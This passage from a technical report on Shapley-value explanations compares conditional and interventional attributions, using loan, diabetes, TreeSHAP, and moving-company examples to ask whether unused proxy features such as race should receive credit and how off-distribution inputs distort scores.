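- If the true temperature is already known, the first reading changes nothing.

The weighted shifts add up to zero, so the first thermometer gets no credit for this prediction, although it would get some for most others.

Such cancellation cannot bring a proxy's score to zero in the global measure that Gnasso studies. This measure is based on how much learning the feature reduces the average squared difference between the model's output and its conditional expectation. Learning a feature cannot increase this average error, so no coalition makes a negative contribution that could offset a positive one. The measure is zero only if, for practically every case in the population, learning the feature leaves the expected output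 unchanged, whatever other features are already known.

### Where the credit comes from

The scores must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average, so any credit for an unused feature changes the total left for the others. We can see this in the loan example from the start if we add a race column to the table of four applicants, with both Northern applicants in one group and both Southern applicants in the other. The model still uses only income and postcode. The first applicant's scores are now as follows.

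| Feature | Conditional, race not listed | Conditional, race listed | Interventional, race not listed | Interventional, race listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode | 12.5 | 8.3 | 10 | 10 |
| Income | 17.5 | 13.3 | 20 | 20 |
| Race | – | 8.3 | – | 0 |

Learning the applicant's race reveals the postcode and raises the expected score from 50 to 75. Race adds this 25 only when it comes first, because either the postcode or the income of 60 already identifies the applicant as a Northerner. It comes first in a third of the orders, so its score is $25/3$, or about 8.3. Postcode and income each lose about 4.2. Listing race changes neither the model nor the applicant, so the conditional scores depend on which unused columns the analyst lists.

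Suppose, more generally, that the bank has $m$ records of some quantity, each of which determines the others, and the model uses only one. Whichever record comes first reveals the output, and the rest add nothing. Mohseni and colleagues prove that every record, used or unused, gets $1/m$ of the difference between the prediction and the average. With ten records, the one the model uses gets a tenth of the credit it would have received alone.

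### Two medical models

Sundararajan and Najmi tested the conditional convention on data from 442 diabetes patients. They fitted a linear model to predict how far the disease had progressed after a year from ten features: age, sex, body mass index, blood pressure and six blood measurements. They used Lasso regression, which tends to set many coefficients to exactly zero. Only body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement had nonzero coefficients, so the model did not use the other seven features. The conditional convention nevertheless gave these seven features nonzero scores across the 20 patients whose predictions were explained.

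It is hard to tell how much of this credit reflects real relationships between the features. Sundararajan and Najmi computed the conditional averages by matching rows in the data, and this method can give a feature credit just because its value is rare. In one of their constructed examples, the model is $y^2$ and does not use $x$. Nearly all cases are $(1, 1)$ or $(1, 2)$, in equal numbers, but a tiny fraction are $(5, 5)$. At $(5, 5)$ the output is 25, against an average of about 2.5. Knowing either $x = 5$ or $y = 5$ identifies the case, so the two features split the difference equally and $x$ gets about 11.25.

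Continuous measurements can make every row rare in this way. If each feature alone identifies the patient, each of the ten gets a tenth of the difference, whether or not the model uses it. Sundararajan and Najmi note that adding a little noise to the diabetes data would produce this result. They also tried counting values within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations of each other as matches. The scores, including those of one unused blood measurement, changed with the width of the match. The experiment shows that an ordinary model can have many unused features with nonzero estimated scores, but it is a poor guide to how large those scores should be.

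In a larger study, Chen and colleagues avoided the matching problem by treating the features as jointly normal and calculating the conditional expectations from their means and covariances. They used a US health survey of 25,535 people and a linear model that predicted death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. They left body mass index out of the model but computed scores for all five features.

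Body mass index scored zero under the interventional convention because its coefficient is zero. In a linear model, a feature's interventional score is its coefficient times its distance from the mean, regardless of how the features are correlated. Under the conditional convention, body mass index got a nonzero score because it is correlated with features in the model. The other four features became relatively less important than when Chen and colleagues computed conditional scores without body mass index. The result depends on the normal approximation, but it cannot be an artefact of unique values.

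### The null-player axiom and the dummy axiom

Conditional scores can be nonzero for an unused feature, even though they satisfy the null-player axiom, which gives zero to a player that adds nothing.

Janzing and colleagues resolve the paradox by distinguishing the model from the game. In their example of two equal binary features, $X_2$ does not affect the model's output but does contribute to the conditional game. When both features are 1, learning only $X_2$ raises the value from $\tfrac12$ to 1. $X_2$ is therefore not a null player in that game, so the null-player axiom does not apply to it.

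The two requirements have different conditions:

- The null-player axiom requires $\phi_i = 0$ if $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S)$ for every coalition $S$.
- The dummy axiom requires $\phi_i = 0$ if changing feature $i$ alone never changes $f$.

Shapley values satisfy the dummy axiom under the interventional value function because every unused feature is a null player, as the proof at the start of this section shows. The axiom fails under the conditional value function, where an unused feature can be an active player.

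The word "dummy" is used for two different conditions, which makes them easy to confuse. Merrick and Taly conflate them when they describe a "player (feature)" that never contributes to the "payoff (prediction)". But there is no disagreement about the mathematics, which is a separate question from whether the dummy axiom is desirable. Chen and colleagues say that conditional scores violate the dummy axiom without violating Shapley's own axioms, and Rozenfeld makes the same point in a footnote.

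Sundararajan and Najmi also report that conditional scores are not linear, meaning that the scores for the sum of two models can differ from the sum of their scores. Their example uses the three kinds of case described above and adds the model $x$ to the model $y^2$. At $(5, 5)$, they give $y$ a score of 22.5 in the model $y^2$, zero in the model $x$, and 13.25 in the combined model. This is the unused-feature problem again, because the first two scores come from leaving the unused feature off each model's list of players. If both features are players throughout, $y$ gets 11.25 in the model $y^2$ and 2 in the model $x$, which add up to 13.25, as linearity requires.

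This affects how one computes scores for models that add together the outputs of many decision trees. Each tree usually splits on only some of the features. For interventional scores, one can explain each tree using only the features it contains and then add up the results, which Filom and colleagues do to speed up the computation. Conditional scores require including every feature for every tree, even those the tree doesn't use.

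### TreeSHAP

The popular TreeSHAP software has two modes. The interventional mode draws values for the unknown features from a background dataset. The path-dependent mode follows neither convention, although its designers meant it to estimate conditional scores. It needs only the trained trees, which store how many training cases went down each branch.

The path-dependent mode evaluates a set of known features by starting at the top of a tree and working down. At a split on a known feature, it takes the branch the explained input would take. At a split on an unknown feature, it takes both branches and averages the results, weighting each by the share of training cases that went that way. A feature that appears in no split does not affect this calculation, so it is a null player and scores zero, even if it is a perfect proxy for a feature in the tree.

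But an unused feature can still appear in a split, and then its score depends on how the tree is built. Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are each 0 or 1 equally often and match in 90% of cases. Tree A has a single split, on $X_2$, and returns $x_2$. Tree B splits on $X_1$ first, then on $X_2$ in both branches, and also returns $x_2$. $X_1$ is unused in both trees because changing it never changes the output. The path-dependent values at the input $(1, 1)$ are as follows.

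| | Tree A | Tree B |
|---|---|---|
| Value with nothing known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Value with $X_1$ known | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Value with $X_2$ known | 1 | 1 |
| Value with both known | 1 | 1 |
| Score of $X_1$ | 0 | 0.2 |
| Score of $X_2$ | 0.5 | 0.3 |

In Tree B, when $X_1$ is known, the calculation follows one branch, where 90% of the training cases had $X_2 = 1$. The two trees compute the same function, but Tree A's scores match the interventional convention and Tree B's match the conditional one.

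A training algorithm would normally choose Tree A here, since the extra split in Tree B achieves nothing. But in an example from Filom and colleagues, the choice between two equivalent trees is very close. The output is 2.03 when $x_2$ is negative. When $x_2$ is positive, the output is 1 if $x_1$ is negative and 2 if $x_1$ is positive. One tree splits on $X_2$ first and the other on $X_1$, and standard measures of split quality rate these splits almost equally. For 27% of the data, the path-dependent scores from the two trees rank the features in opposite orders. Interventional scores are the same for both trees because they depend only on the function.

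In the tree that splits on $X_2$ first, the path-dependent mode matches neither convention because it mixes conditional and interventional averages in the same game. If only $X_2$ is known, the calculation follows one branch and averages over the training cases there, which is a conditional average given the sign of $X_2$. If only $X_1$ is known, the calculation weights the branches of the $X_2$ split by their overall shares, ignoring the value of $X_1$, which is an interventional average. The order of the splits determines which kind of average applies to each coalition.

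In *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024) prove that path-dependent scores need not approach the interventional ones even with unlimited data. Filom and colleagues show that the path-dependent game does not estimate the conditional game either. When Sundararajan and Najmi asked Scott Lundberg, who co-created SHAP, what distribution TreeSHAP assumes, he answered "the distribution generated by the tree". If the features are independent, the path-dependent game agrees with the interventional game computed on the training data.

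According to the SHAP documentation, the package's tree explainer has defaulted to "auto" since version 0.47. This setting selects the interventional mode if the user provides a background dataset and the path-dependent mode if not. Gnasso writes that recent releases default to the interventional value function, but this is true only when the user provides background data.

This is probably common. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) describes the path-dependent variant as the most widely used in practice because it is fast, and Liu and colleagues report that the tree libraries XGBoost and LightGBM both use it. In either mode, a feature that no tree splits on gets exactly zero. Computing the conditional score of such a feature requires a different tool, such as the shapr package, which Gnasso lists as offering a broad range of conditional estimators.

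## The argument that an unused feature should score zero

Defenders of the interventional convention say race should score zero in the loan example because changing it doesn't affect the output. The idea that an unused feature should score zero is older than SHAP.

### Quantitative Input Influence

Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, wanted to find out which inputs a decision system uses when they are correlated. In their main example, a moving company's software screens applicants using data that include gender and weight-lifting ability, and the men tend to be better lifters. Whether the software relies on gender or lifting ability matters legally, because a company that selects for strength may be able to defend doing so as a business necessity.

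Suppose the software approves 20% of women. An analyst replaces each woman's recorded gender with a random value, and the number of women approved stays the same. The analyst then does this with lifting ability instead, and approvals of women rise by 20%. The software therefore uses lifting ability and not gender, however closely gender tracks its decisions. The Quantitative Input Influence (QII) of input $i$ is the change that this kind of replacement makes to some quantity of interest $Q$, such as the approval rate for women:

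$$\iota(i) = Q(X) - Q(X_{-i}U_i),$$

where $X_{-i}U_i$ is a case whose $i$-th input has been swapped for a random draw $U_i$.

Changing one input at a time can miss influences. If a system approves only people who are old and have a high income, changing either input alone doesn't affect the decision for a young applicant with a low income. Datta and colleagues therefore randomize sets of inputs together and use the Shapley value to divide the joint effect among them. For a single prediction, randomizing one set of inputs is the same as knowing only the others, so the scores equal the interventional scores. Datta and colleagues define QII for a set by drawing the whole set from its joint distribution, although Merrick and Taly describe it as drawing each unknown feature separately.

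They also trained classifiers with and without gender as an input, on census data about income and on survey data about arrests. For logistic regression on the census data, the correlation between gender and the classifier's output was 0.218 with gender as an input and 0.215 without it. The average QII of gender fell from 0.036 to zero. The definition guaranteed the zero, so the more informative result is the correlation, which barely changed. An auditor could not have used it to tell whether the classifier had access to gender.

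### The causal argument

Janzing and colleagues say that the work on QII already contained their ideas, at least implicitly. They restated them as an argument about SHAP, which has four premises:

1. An attribution explains the model's output.
2. The inputs of the program are the causes of that output.
3. One can set the inputs independently of the real-world attributes they record.
4. Setting some inputs leaves the others with their ordinary joint distribution.

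They conclude that the interventional value function is the right one, which means that unused features score zero.

The argument relies on causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. In the first diagram, a hidden variable $Z$ affects $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$, and these three affect $Y$. Observing that $X_1 = x_1$ tells us something about $Z$, and hence about $X_2$ and $X_3$, so the expected value of $Y$ changes partly because of them. Setting $X_1$ by hand removes the arrow from $Z$ to $X_1$, and $X_2$ and $X_3$ keep their ordinary distribution:

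$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_1 = x_1)] = \int \mathbb{E}[Y \mid x_1, x_2, x_3]\, p(x_2, x_3)\, dx_2\, dx_3.$$

The conditional expectation would have $p(x_2, x_3 \mid x_1)$ in place of $p(x_2, x_3)$.

The second diagram describes a program in use, and here every feature appears twice. The true feature $\tilde X_j$ might be the applicant's actual postcode, and the input $X_j$ is the postcode on the form. An arrow runs from each true feature to its input, and from each input to the output $Y = f(X)$. The true features can be related to each other in any way, but no arrows connect the inputs. Normally each input simply copies its true feature. If we set the inputs in $S$ to $x_S$, we cut the arrows leading into them, while the other inputs go on copying their true features. The expected output is then

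$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, \tilde X_{\bar S})] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})].$$

The last expression is the interventional value function. To derive it, we did not need to know how race, postcode and income affect one another in the city.

### Testing the premises

Supporters of either convention can accept the first premise, because conditional scores also divide up the model's output. The argument therefore requires the stronger claim that explaining an output means identifying what caused it. Rozenfeld makes this claim, writing that explainability is ultimately about causality, and uses it to attack the conditional convention.

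Rozenfeld argues that the conditional convention treats correlation as causation. With two features, the conditional score is an average over the two orders in which they can be added. In the loan example without race, postcode gets 25 and income 5 if postcode comes first, while postcode gets 0 and income 30 if income comes first. Rozenfeld points out that the first pair of scores would be appropriate if postcode caused income, and the second if income caused postcode. The conditional scores of 12.5 and 17.5 therefore average two incompatible causal assumptions. The algebra is right, but his conclusion follows only if the scores are read causally. They can also be read as measuring how much information each feature provides about the output, which doesn't require either feature to cause the other.

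The second premise is true, but only because $Y$ is the program's output and not the outcome it predicts. As with the barometer and the rain, changing an input can change the prediction without changing the real outcome. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, work out when the effect of changing an input reveals a direct cause of that outcome. In the simplest case, the data must contain every relevant variable, no feature can be an effect of the outcome, the model must reproduce the outcome's conditional probabilities exactly, and the dependences in the data must match the causal diagram. Even then, an unused feature can be an indirect cause of the outcome.

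The argument depends mostly on its third premise. In the earlier example, a model predicts strokes from blood pressure alone, and exercise lowers blood pressure. A patient's predicted risk falls if they take up exercise, but stays the same if a clerk types a higher exercise figure into the program. Both are interventions on exercise, and the notation $do(\cdot)$ does not distinguish between them. Raskutti and colleagues, for instance, write the value function of causal Shapley values as $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$, the same expression that Janzing and colleagues use for the interventional one. In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) choose not to separate inputs from true features, so an unused feature can get credit.

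The third premise is hardly an idealization when applied to software, since anyone who controls the inputs can enter whatever values they like. Whether the premise changes the question depends on who is asking. A score of zero for exercise is the right answer for a developer who wants to know which columns the stroke program depends on, but it would mislead a patient deciding whether to exercise.

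The fourth premise can fail when the software computes one feature from others. Kumar and colleagues mention a model with an engineered feature $X_3 = X_1X_2$. If the software computes this product, entering a new $X_1$ also changes $X_3$, so $X_3$ does not keep its ordinary distribution. The premise holds again if we count only the entered values as inputs and treat the multiplication as part of $f$, but this can change which features are unused. For example, if the model returns $x_3$, then $X_1$ is unused when $X_3$ is a separate input but used when the multiplication is part of the model.

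Once the list of inputs is settled, a much weaker assumption than the fourth premise is enough to give an unused feature a score of zero. The proof in the previous section requires only that the unknown features be drawn without regard to the known values. The case for giving unused features zero is therefore stronger than the case for the interventional convention in particular.

### The numerical experiments

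Janzing and colleagues also compared the two conventions numerically, using linear models. For a linear model with coefficients $\alpha_j$,

$$f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)] = \sum_j \alpha_j\,(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j]),$$

and they took $\alpha_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$ to be the true contribution of feature $j$. The error of a score is its distance from this number.

The first experiment simulated three jointly normal features 1,000 times, with a new random covariance matrix, set of coefficients and input to explain each time. The first feature's coefficient was always zero. The second experiment had ten features, three of them with zero coefficients. The third used 10,299 records from smartphone motion sensors, each with 561 features. Each of its 1,000 runs picked four features at random, fitted a linear model that predicted one from the other three, and explained a randomly chosen record. The interventional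 scores came from the SHAP package and the conditional scores from shapr.

The interventional scores were closer to the assumed true contributions. In the simulations, the most precise of these scores were mainly those of the features with zero coefficients.

This result was inevitable because a feature's interventional score in a linear model *is* $\alpha_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$. The only error comes from estimating the average from a sample, and a coefficient of zero removes even that. Anyone who thinks a proxy deserves credit would reject this formula as the benchmark. The experiments illustrate how interventional and conditional scores differ when features are dependent, although some of the difference in the smartphone experiment may come from the approximation used to estimate the conditional scores.

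### The dummy axiom and Baseline Shapley

Sundararajan and Najmi also conclude that an unused feature should score zero, but they do not rely on a causal argument. They treat the dummy axiom as a natural requirement because a dummy feature is one the model does not use. They also object more broadly that Shapley's axioms make sense as properties of the model but have no natural interpretation as properties of the conditional game.

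The method they propose, Baseline Shapley, compares the explained input $x$ with one chosen baseline input $x'$. A feature outside the coalition takes its baseline value:

$$v(S) = f(x_S;\, x'_{N \setminus S}).$$

When features are continuous, infinitely many methods satisfy versions of Shapley's axioms that refer to the model, so Sundararajan and Najmi need further axioms to single one out. They prove that, under minor technical conditions, Baseline Shapley is the only method that satisfies the dummy axiom, linearity, symmetry, affine scale invariance and demand monotonicity. Affine scale invariance means that switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit must not change a temperature's score. Demand monotonicity means that if the output never falls when a feature rises, raising that feature must not lower its score.

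Replacing demand monotonicity with the proportionality axiom singles out a different method, integrated gradients, which adds up the model's derivatives along a straight line from the baseline to the explained input. The two methods can score used features differently. For the model $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an explained input of $(5,1)$, integrated gradients gives the whole output of 1 to $x_2$. Baseline Shapley gives each feature one half, because raising either feature alone leaves the minimum at 0. (Sundararajan and Najmi print 2.5 and −1.5, which does not match their formula.) Both methods give an unused feature zero, because both uniqueness theorems assume the dummy axiom.

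The theorem also doesn't carry over fully to the interventional convention, which averages over many baselines. Suppose a model adds two independent features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, each equal to 1 or 2. If $X_1$ is 2 with probability $p$ and $X_2$ with probability $q$, their scores at $(2,2)$ are $1-p$ and $1-q$, which differ when $p \neq q$. Sundararajan and Najmi count this difference as a failure of symmetry, because the model treats the two features alike. Janzing and colleagues find it reasonable, because the feature whose value is farther from its average moves the output farther from the output's average.

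### Does the dummy axiom assume the conclusion?

Shapley's theorem relies on the null-player axiom, which is about the game. It therefore gives no reason to adopt the dummy axiom, which is about the model. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) calls these axioms "Pointwise Null" and "Functional Null", respectively. Someone who believes a proxy deserves credit will reject the dummy axiom, so citing it against them assumes the point in dispute.

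Datta and colleagues explain the axiom informally by saying that a feature that never provides information about an outcome should have no influence. Race does provide information about the loan score, so their explanation, taken literally, is compatible with giving race some credit, although their method gives it none.

Two arguments support the axiom without circularity. The zero score follows from the premises of the causal argument, provided one accepts the causal sense of "explain". The other argument is based on what happens when a method breaks the axiom. Sundararajan and Najmi imagine a fairness review that requires a model not to use a certain feature. The model does not use it, but the reviewers compute conditional scores, see a large score for the feature and wrongly conclude that the model is sensitive to it.

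Reviewers can make this mistake only if they take a nonzero score as evidence that the model uses the feature. A reviewer who knew what conditional scores measure wouldn't do that, but many users don't know. Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which data scientists used interpretability tools, including SHAP, and many misunderstood what the scores represented but still relied on them to judge whether a model was ready for deployment. The study did not test for this particular misreading, but its findings make the misreading more plausible.

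### Scores as comparisons with other cases

Merrick and Taly support the interventional convention by giving its scores a concrete meaning. People usually explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with a more normal one, as the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller argued in their norm theory. A student who gets a B+, for example, might ask why it wasn't an A−. Merrick and Taly therefore compare the explained input with one reference input at a time, using the same game as Baseline Shapley. They prove that the interventional score is the average of the scores from these comparisons.

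The loan table shows how this works. The explained applicant lives in the North, earns 60 and scores 80.

| Reference applicant | Reference score | Postcode | Income | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (North, 60) | 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (North, 50) | 70 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 (South, 30) | 30 | 20 | 30 | 0 |
| 4 (South, 20) | 20 | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| Average | 50 | 10 | 20 | 0 |

The averages are the interventional scores from the beginning of the report. Race gets zero in every row because swapping one person's race for another's never changes the output.

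Conditional scores cannot be interpreted as comparing the applicant with a fixed group, because the rows they average over change from one coalition to the next.

A feature's average score can be small even when its scores in individual comparisons are large. Merrick and Taly explained a model's prediction that people would rent 210 bicycles in a certain hour. The hour of the day had an average score of only about 3 because its positive and negative scores mostly cancelled, but it had the largest absolute score in more than 60% of the individual comparisons. An unused feature scores zero in every comparison, so looking at the comparisons separately helps distinguish it from a used feature with a small average.

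Users can also choose the reference group to suit their question. Merrick and Taly examined a loan applicant rejected with a predicted default risk of 0.28. The applicant's debt-to-income ratio scored 0.00 when the reference group was all applicants and 0.03 when it was accepted applicants only. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a baseline that matches an applicant on features the applicant cannot change, such as age. Age then scores zero even if the model uses it, so a zero with this baseline is not evidence that a feature is unused.

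Kumar and colleagues object that the average prediction is often a poor point of contrast, because it may not be the prediction for any actual case. Nobody in the loan table scores 50, for example. Comparing the applicant with actual people avoids this problem. Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that people select a few contrasts that matter to them, while a Shapley value averages over every order in which the features could be added. Merrick and Taly let the user choose the references but still average over the orders, and they concede that axioms do not guarantee a relevant explanation.

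Heskes and colleagues use norm theory to argue against the interventional convention. Suppose a model predicts bicycle rentals from temperature and ignores the season. A day at 13 degrees gets the same interventional scores in autumn as in winter, although 13 degrees is unusually warm for winter. A defender of the convention could answer by comparing the winter day only with other winter days. The temperature's score would then reflect how warm the day was for the season, and the season would still score zero.

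### Does crediting a proxy hide the feature in use?

Merrick and Taly's version of the moving company, from the previous section, hires on gender alone, yet the conditional convention gives gender and lifting ability equal credit for hiring a man who lifts well. If lifting ability were half the reason, the company might have some basis for a business-necessity defence. In this case the conditional scores would help a discriminating employer, because they shift credit from gender to lifting ability.

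The opposite worry is that a zero score for race could reassure an auditor about a bank that discriminates by postcode. Datta and colleagues agree that removing a protected attribute from a model does not prevent discrimination. They keep the zero score, but also take the gap between two groups' outcomes as a quantity of interest and measure how much it changes when each input is randomized. In one of their classifiers, which predicted income from census data, marital status had more influence on the gap between men and women than sex did, even though sex was also an input.

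The same test works on the loan table with the race column from the previous section. The two racial groups' average scores are 75 and 25, a gap of 50. If the bank assigned postcodes at random, the average scores would be 65 and 35, so postcode accounts for 20 points of the gap. Randomizing income instead would leave a gap of 20, so income accounts for 30 points. Randomizing race would change nothing. The auditor would learn that the model treats the groups very differently and does so through postcode and income.

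## Inputs that could not occur in real data

Randomizing postcodes, as in the auditor's test, gives some applicants a combination of postcode and income that no real applicant has. The interventional convention does the same whenever it overwrites the known features. The main objection to the convention is that it therefore often runs the model on off-distribution inputs, which are combinations of values that rarely or never occur in real data.

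Some of these combinations of feature values are impossible. Rozenfeld gives the example of a model whose features include a person's age and whether they hold a driving licence, in a place where nobody under 16 can hold one. Suppose we explain the prediction for a licensed 40-year-old. When only the licence is known, the interventional convention gives a licence to everyone in the data, including ten-year-olds, and averages the model's outputs. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, give the examples of retired children and people who finished high school before they were born.

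The engineered feature $X_3 = X_1X_2$ from the previous section makes nearly every altered input impossible. Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the explained input is $(2, 3, 6)$. With $X_1$ and $X_2$ fixed at 2 and 3, the convention draws $X_3$ independently of them and might produce $(2, 3, -1)$. No training case breaks the product rule, so the training data did not show what the model should return for this input. Kumar and colleagues object that such outputs affect a real case's scores even though they may not be relevant to it. Checking for correlation wouldn't reveal the problem, because every pair of the three features has a correlation of zero.

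### Scores of 11 and −10

Consider again the bank with two records of each applicant's income, $X_1$ from the form and $X_2$ from the employer, which always match. Suppose its model is

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 11x_1 - 10x_2.$$

For every real applicant, this is their income. The example here uses the four incomes from the loan table (60, 50, 30 and 20, with an average of 40) and explains the score of the applicant who earns 60.

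| Known records | Conditional value | Interventional value |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40 | 40 |
| Form only | 60 | 260 |
| Employer only | 60 | −160 |
| Both | 60 | 60 |

The 260 is the model's average output when the income on the form is 60 and the employer's figure is 60, 50, 30 or 20. The two incomes don't match in the last three of these inputs. The model outputs 160, 360 and 460 for them, but no real applicant scores more than 60.

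The difference to explain is 20. The interventional scores are 220 for the form and −200 for the employer's record, which are 11 and −10 times the applicant's deviation from the average. The conditional scores are 10 each, half the deviation.

This is the reverse of the puzzle about race, where the conditional convention gave credit to a feature the model did not use. The interventional convention here gives two features large, opposite credits for behaviour that no real case shows. Among real applicants, one extra unit of income always goes with one extra unit of score, never with 11 or −10.

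The interventional scores still describe the program correctly. If a clerk typed 61 instead of 60 for the form figure alone, the score would rise by 11. But the bank might have arrived at this model by accident, because every model of the form $x_1 + c\,(x_2 - x_1)$ fits the data equally well. The interventional scores are $1-c$ and $c$ times the deviation, so they could take almost any value, while the conditional scores are half the deviation each, whatever $c$ is. Scores that depend on inputs that could not occur in real data can therefore be misleading about what a model does on real cases.

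### How trained models extrapolate

Ordinary training can produce behaviour similar to that of the bank's contrived model. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, studied permutation importance, which shuffles one column of the data and measures how much the model's error rises. Permutation importance alters rows in the same way as the interventional convention does when all features but one are known, though it is not a Shapley value.

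The simulated target was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. The first five features had a coefficient of 1, and the others had coefficients of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. Each feature was uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so its importance should follow the size of its coefficient. Random forests (averages of many decision trees), small neural networks and linear models were trained on 2,000 cases at a time.

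When the features were independent, the linear models, forests and neural networks all ranked them correctly. When the first two features had a correlation parameter of 0.9, the linear models still ranked all the features correctly, but the forests and neural networks ranked those two above the other three features with the same coefficient, and often above the feature with a coefficient of 1.2. The distortion therefore appeared only when features were dependent and the model was flexible.

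A simpler simulation shows where the error comes from. The target was $x_1$ plus noise, and $x_2$ was irrelevant but strongly correlated with $x_1$. The data therefore lay near the diagonal of a square, with almost none in the corners where one feature is high and the other low. The forests' predictions depended on $x_1$ alone near the data, but also on $x_2$ in the nearly empty corners.

This happens because a tree returns the average outcome of the training cases in the same box as the input. A box that covers the corner where $x_1$ is high and $x_2$ is low must extend far enough to include some training data. In some trees it includes cases where both features are high, and in others cases where both are low. The forest averages the trees' predictions, so its prediction in the corner is wrong and changes with $x_2$. The neural networks' predictions in the corners instead varied widely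 from one training run to the next.

The forest uses $x_2$, so a nonzero interventional score for it would be correct. But that score could come almost entirely from the corners, so it would be poor evidence that $x_2$ affects the prediction for any real case.

### Outliers and shellfish

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, tested Shapley values on a task where they considered the right explanation to be known. They generated 10,000 cases with 20 features each. In 99% of cases, the normal ones, all 20 features were noisy readings of the same hidden number, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite number. An outlier detector called an isolation forest classified every case correctly.

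An explanation of an outlier counted as correct if the first five features got the five highest scores. About a quarter of the interventional explanations were wrong when there was very little noise, and two thirds were wrong at the highest noise level. The conditional explanations had a much lower error rate, but Frye and colleagues had the advantage of drawing from the true conditional distributions, which real applications have to estimate.

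Take an outlier whose first five features are near 1 and whose other features are near 0, and suppose only features 6 to 10 are known. The interventional convention fills in the other 15 from a random case, and about half the time that case has values near 1. The detector flags the resulting mixture of zeros and ones as an outlier, even though it includes none of the original case's five abnormal values. Features 6 to 10 then get credit for making the case look abnormal.

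Frye and colleagues attribute the errors to the model's uncontrolled behaviour away from the data. But the detector correctly flags a mixture of zeros and ones, because no normal case looks like that. The problem is using such mixtures as the comparison when the question is why this case differs from normal ones. The experiment is strong evidence against using interventional scores to answer that question. It doesn't address whether a proxy deserves credit, because it includes no unused feature with a known correct score.

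In another experiment, Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict whether an abalone, a kind of shellfish, was older than the median age. Seven of its eight features were closely related lengths and weights. For each feature, they averaged the scores for the probability of the correct answer over all the cases, and they interpret this average as the feature's share of the model's accuracy. The conditional averages were all positive, but one feature had a large negative interventional average, which on their interpretation suggests that the network would be more accurate without it. A defender of the interventional convention could accept this result but reject the interpretation, since a model can respond strongly to two related measurements in opposite directions, as the bank's model does.

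Frye and colleagues also measured how well each value function predicts the model's output from the known features alone. On the abalone data, the mean squared error was 0.065 for the interventional value function and 0.020 for their best estimate of the conditional one. On survey data about drug use, the errors were 0.063 and 0.044. The conditional expectation is by definition the prediction with the lowest mean squared error, so this comparison shows that their estimates are good but does not settle the dispute. The experiments of Janzing and colleagues do not settle it either, because their benchmark was the interventional formula.

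The conditional convention doesn't entirely avoid rare inputs either, because when the known values are rare, so is every input in the conditional average. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, prove that large changes to a model's outputs on rare inputs can cause large changes in conditional values too.

### Shuffling within plausible limits

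Several methods change a feature while trying to avoid implausible inputs. For permutation importance, one can replace a feature's value with a random draw from its distribution given all the other features. Borgonovo and colleagues approximate this by transforming each feature so that it is normally distributed, predicting it from the others, shuffling the prediction errors among the cases and converting back. They prove that the new cases follow the same distribution as the data if the transformed features are jointly normal.

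An unused feature still gets zero. For a linear model fitted by least squares, Hooker and Mentch show that the expected importance of feature $j$ is

$$2\hat\beta_j^2 \sum_{i} \mathrm{Var}(x_{ij} \mid x_{i,-j}),$$

where $\hat\beta_j$ is its coefficient and the sum runs over the cases. This is zero if the coefficient is zero, but also if the other features determine feature $j$. Both of the bank's income records would therefore get zero, although income determines the whole score. The method measures only what a feature contributes beyond the others, and it gives an average importance over many cases, so it doesn't divide up a single prediction.

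### Restricting the average to plausible inputs

Taufiq and colleagues keep the Shapley value but change the value function. They overwrite the known features as the interventional convention does, discard the altered cases that fall outside a region $\mathcal{Z}$ of plausible inputs, and average the outputs for the rest:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S),\, X \in \mathcal{Z}\big].$$

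The region might contain every input whose probability density exceeds some threshold, or be the smallest region that contains, say, 99.9% of the data. If two models differ by at most $\delta$ inside the region, their values differ by at most $\delta$ for every coalition, regardless of their outputs outside it.

The drawback is that an unused feature can get credit again, because its value can determine which values of the other features are plausible. In the earlier moving company example, the model recommends every man and no woman, and no woman in the data lifts well. Suppose the plausible region contains exactly the combinations that occur in the data. If we know only that an applicant lifts well, we must discard every altered case in which the applicant is a woman, so the expected output rises from 0.9 to 1 and lifting gets credit. If we know only that the applicant lifts poorly, both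 sexes remain plausible, so the expected output stays at 0.9 and lifting gets zero credit.

Yeh and colleagues propose a different compromise, the joint baseline value function. It compares the explained input $x$ with one baseline $x'$, as Baseline Shapley does, but multiplies the output by the density $p$ of the data:

$$v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})\; p(x_S, x'_{\bar S}).$$

An impossible input has a density of zero, so the model's output for it has no effect. The table below applies each method to two male applicants at the moving company. The joint baseline method uses a woman who lifts poorly as the baseline and the probability of each combination as its density.

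| Method | Man who lifts well: male, lifting | Man who lifts poorly: male, lifting |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.10, 0 | 0.10, 0 |
| Conditional | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.15, −0.05 |
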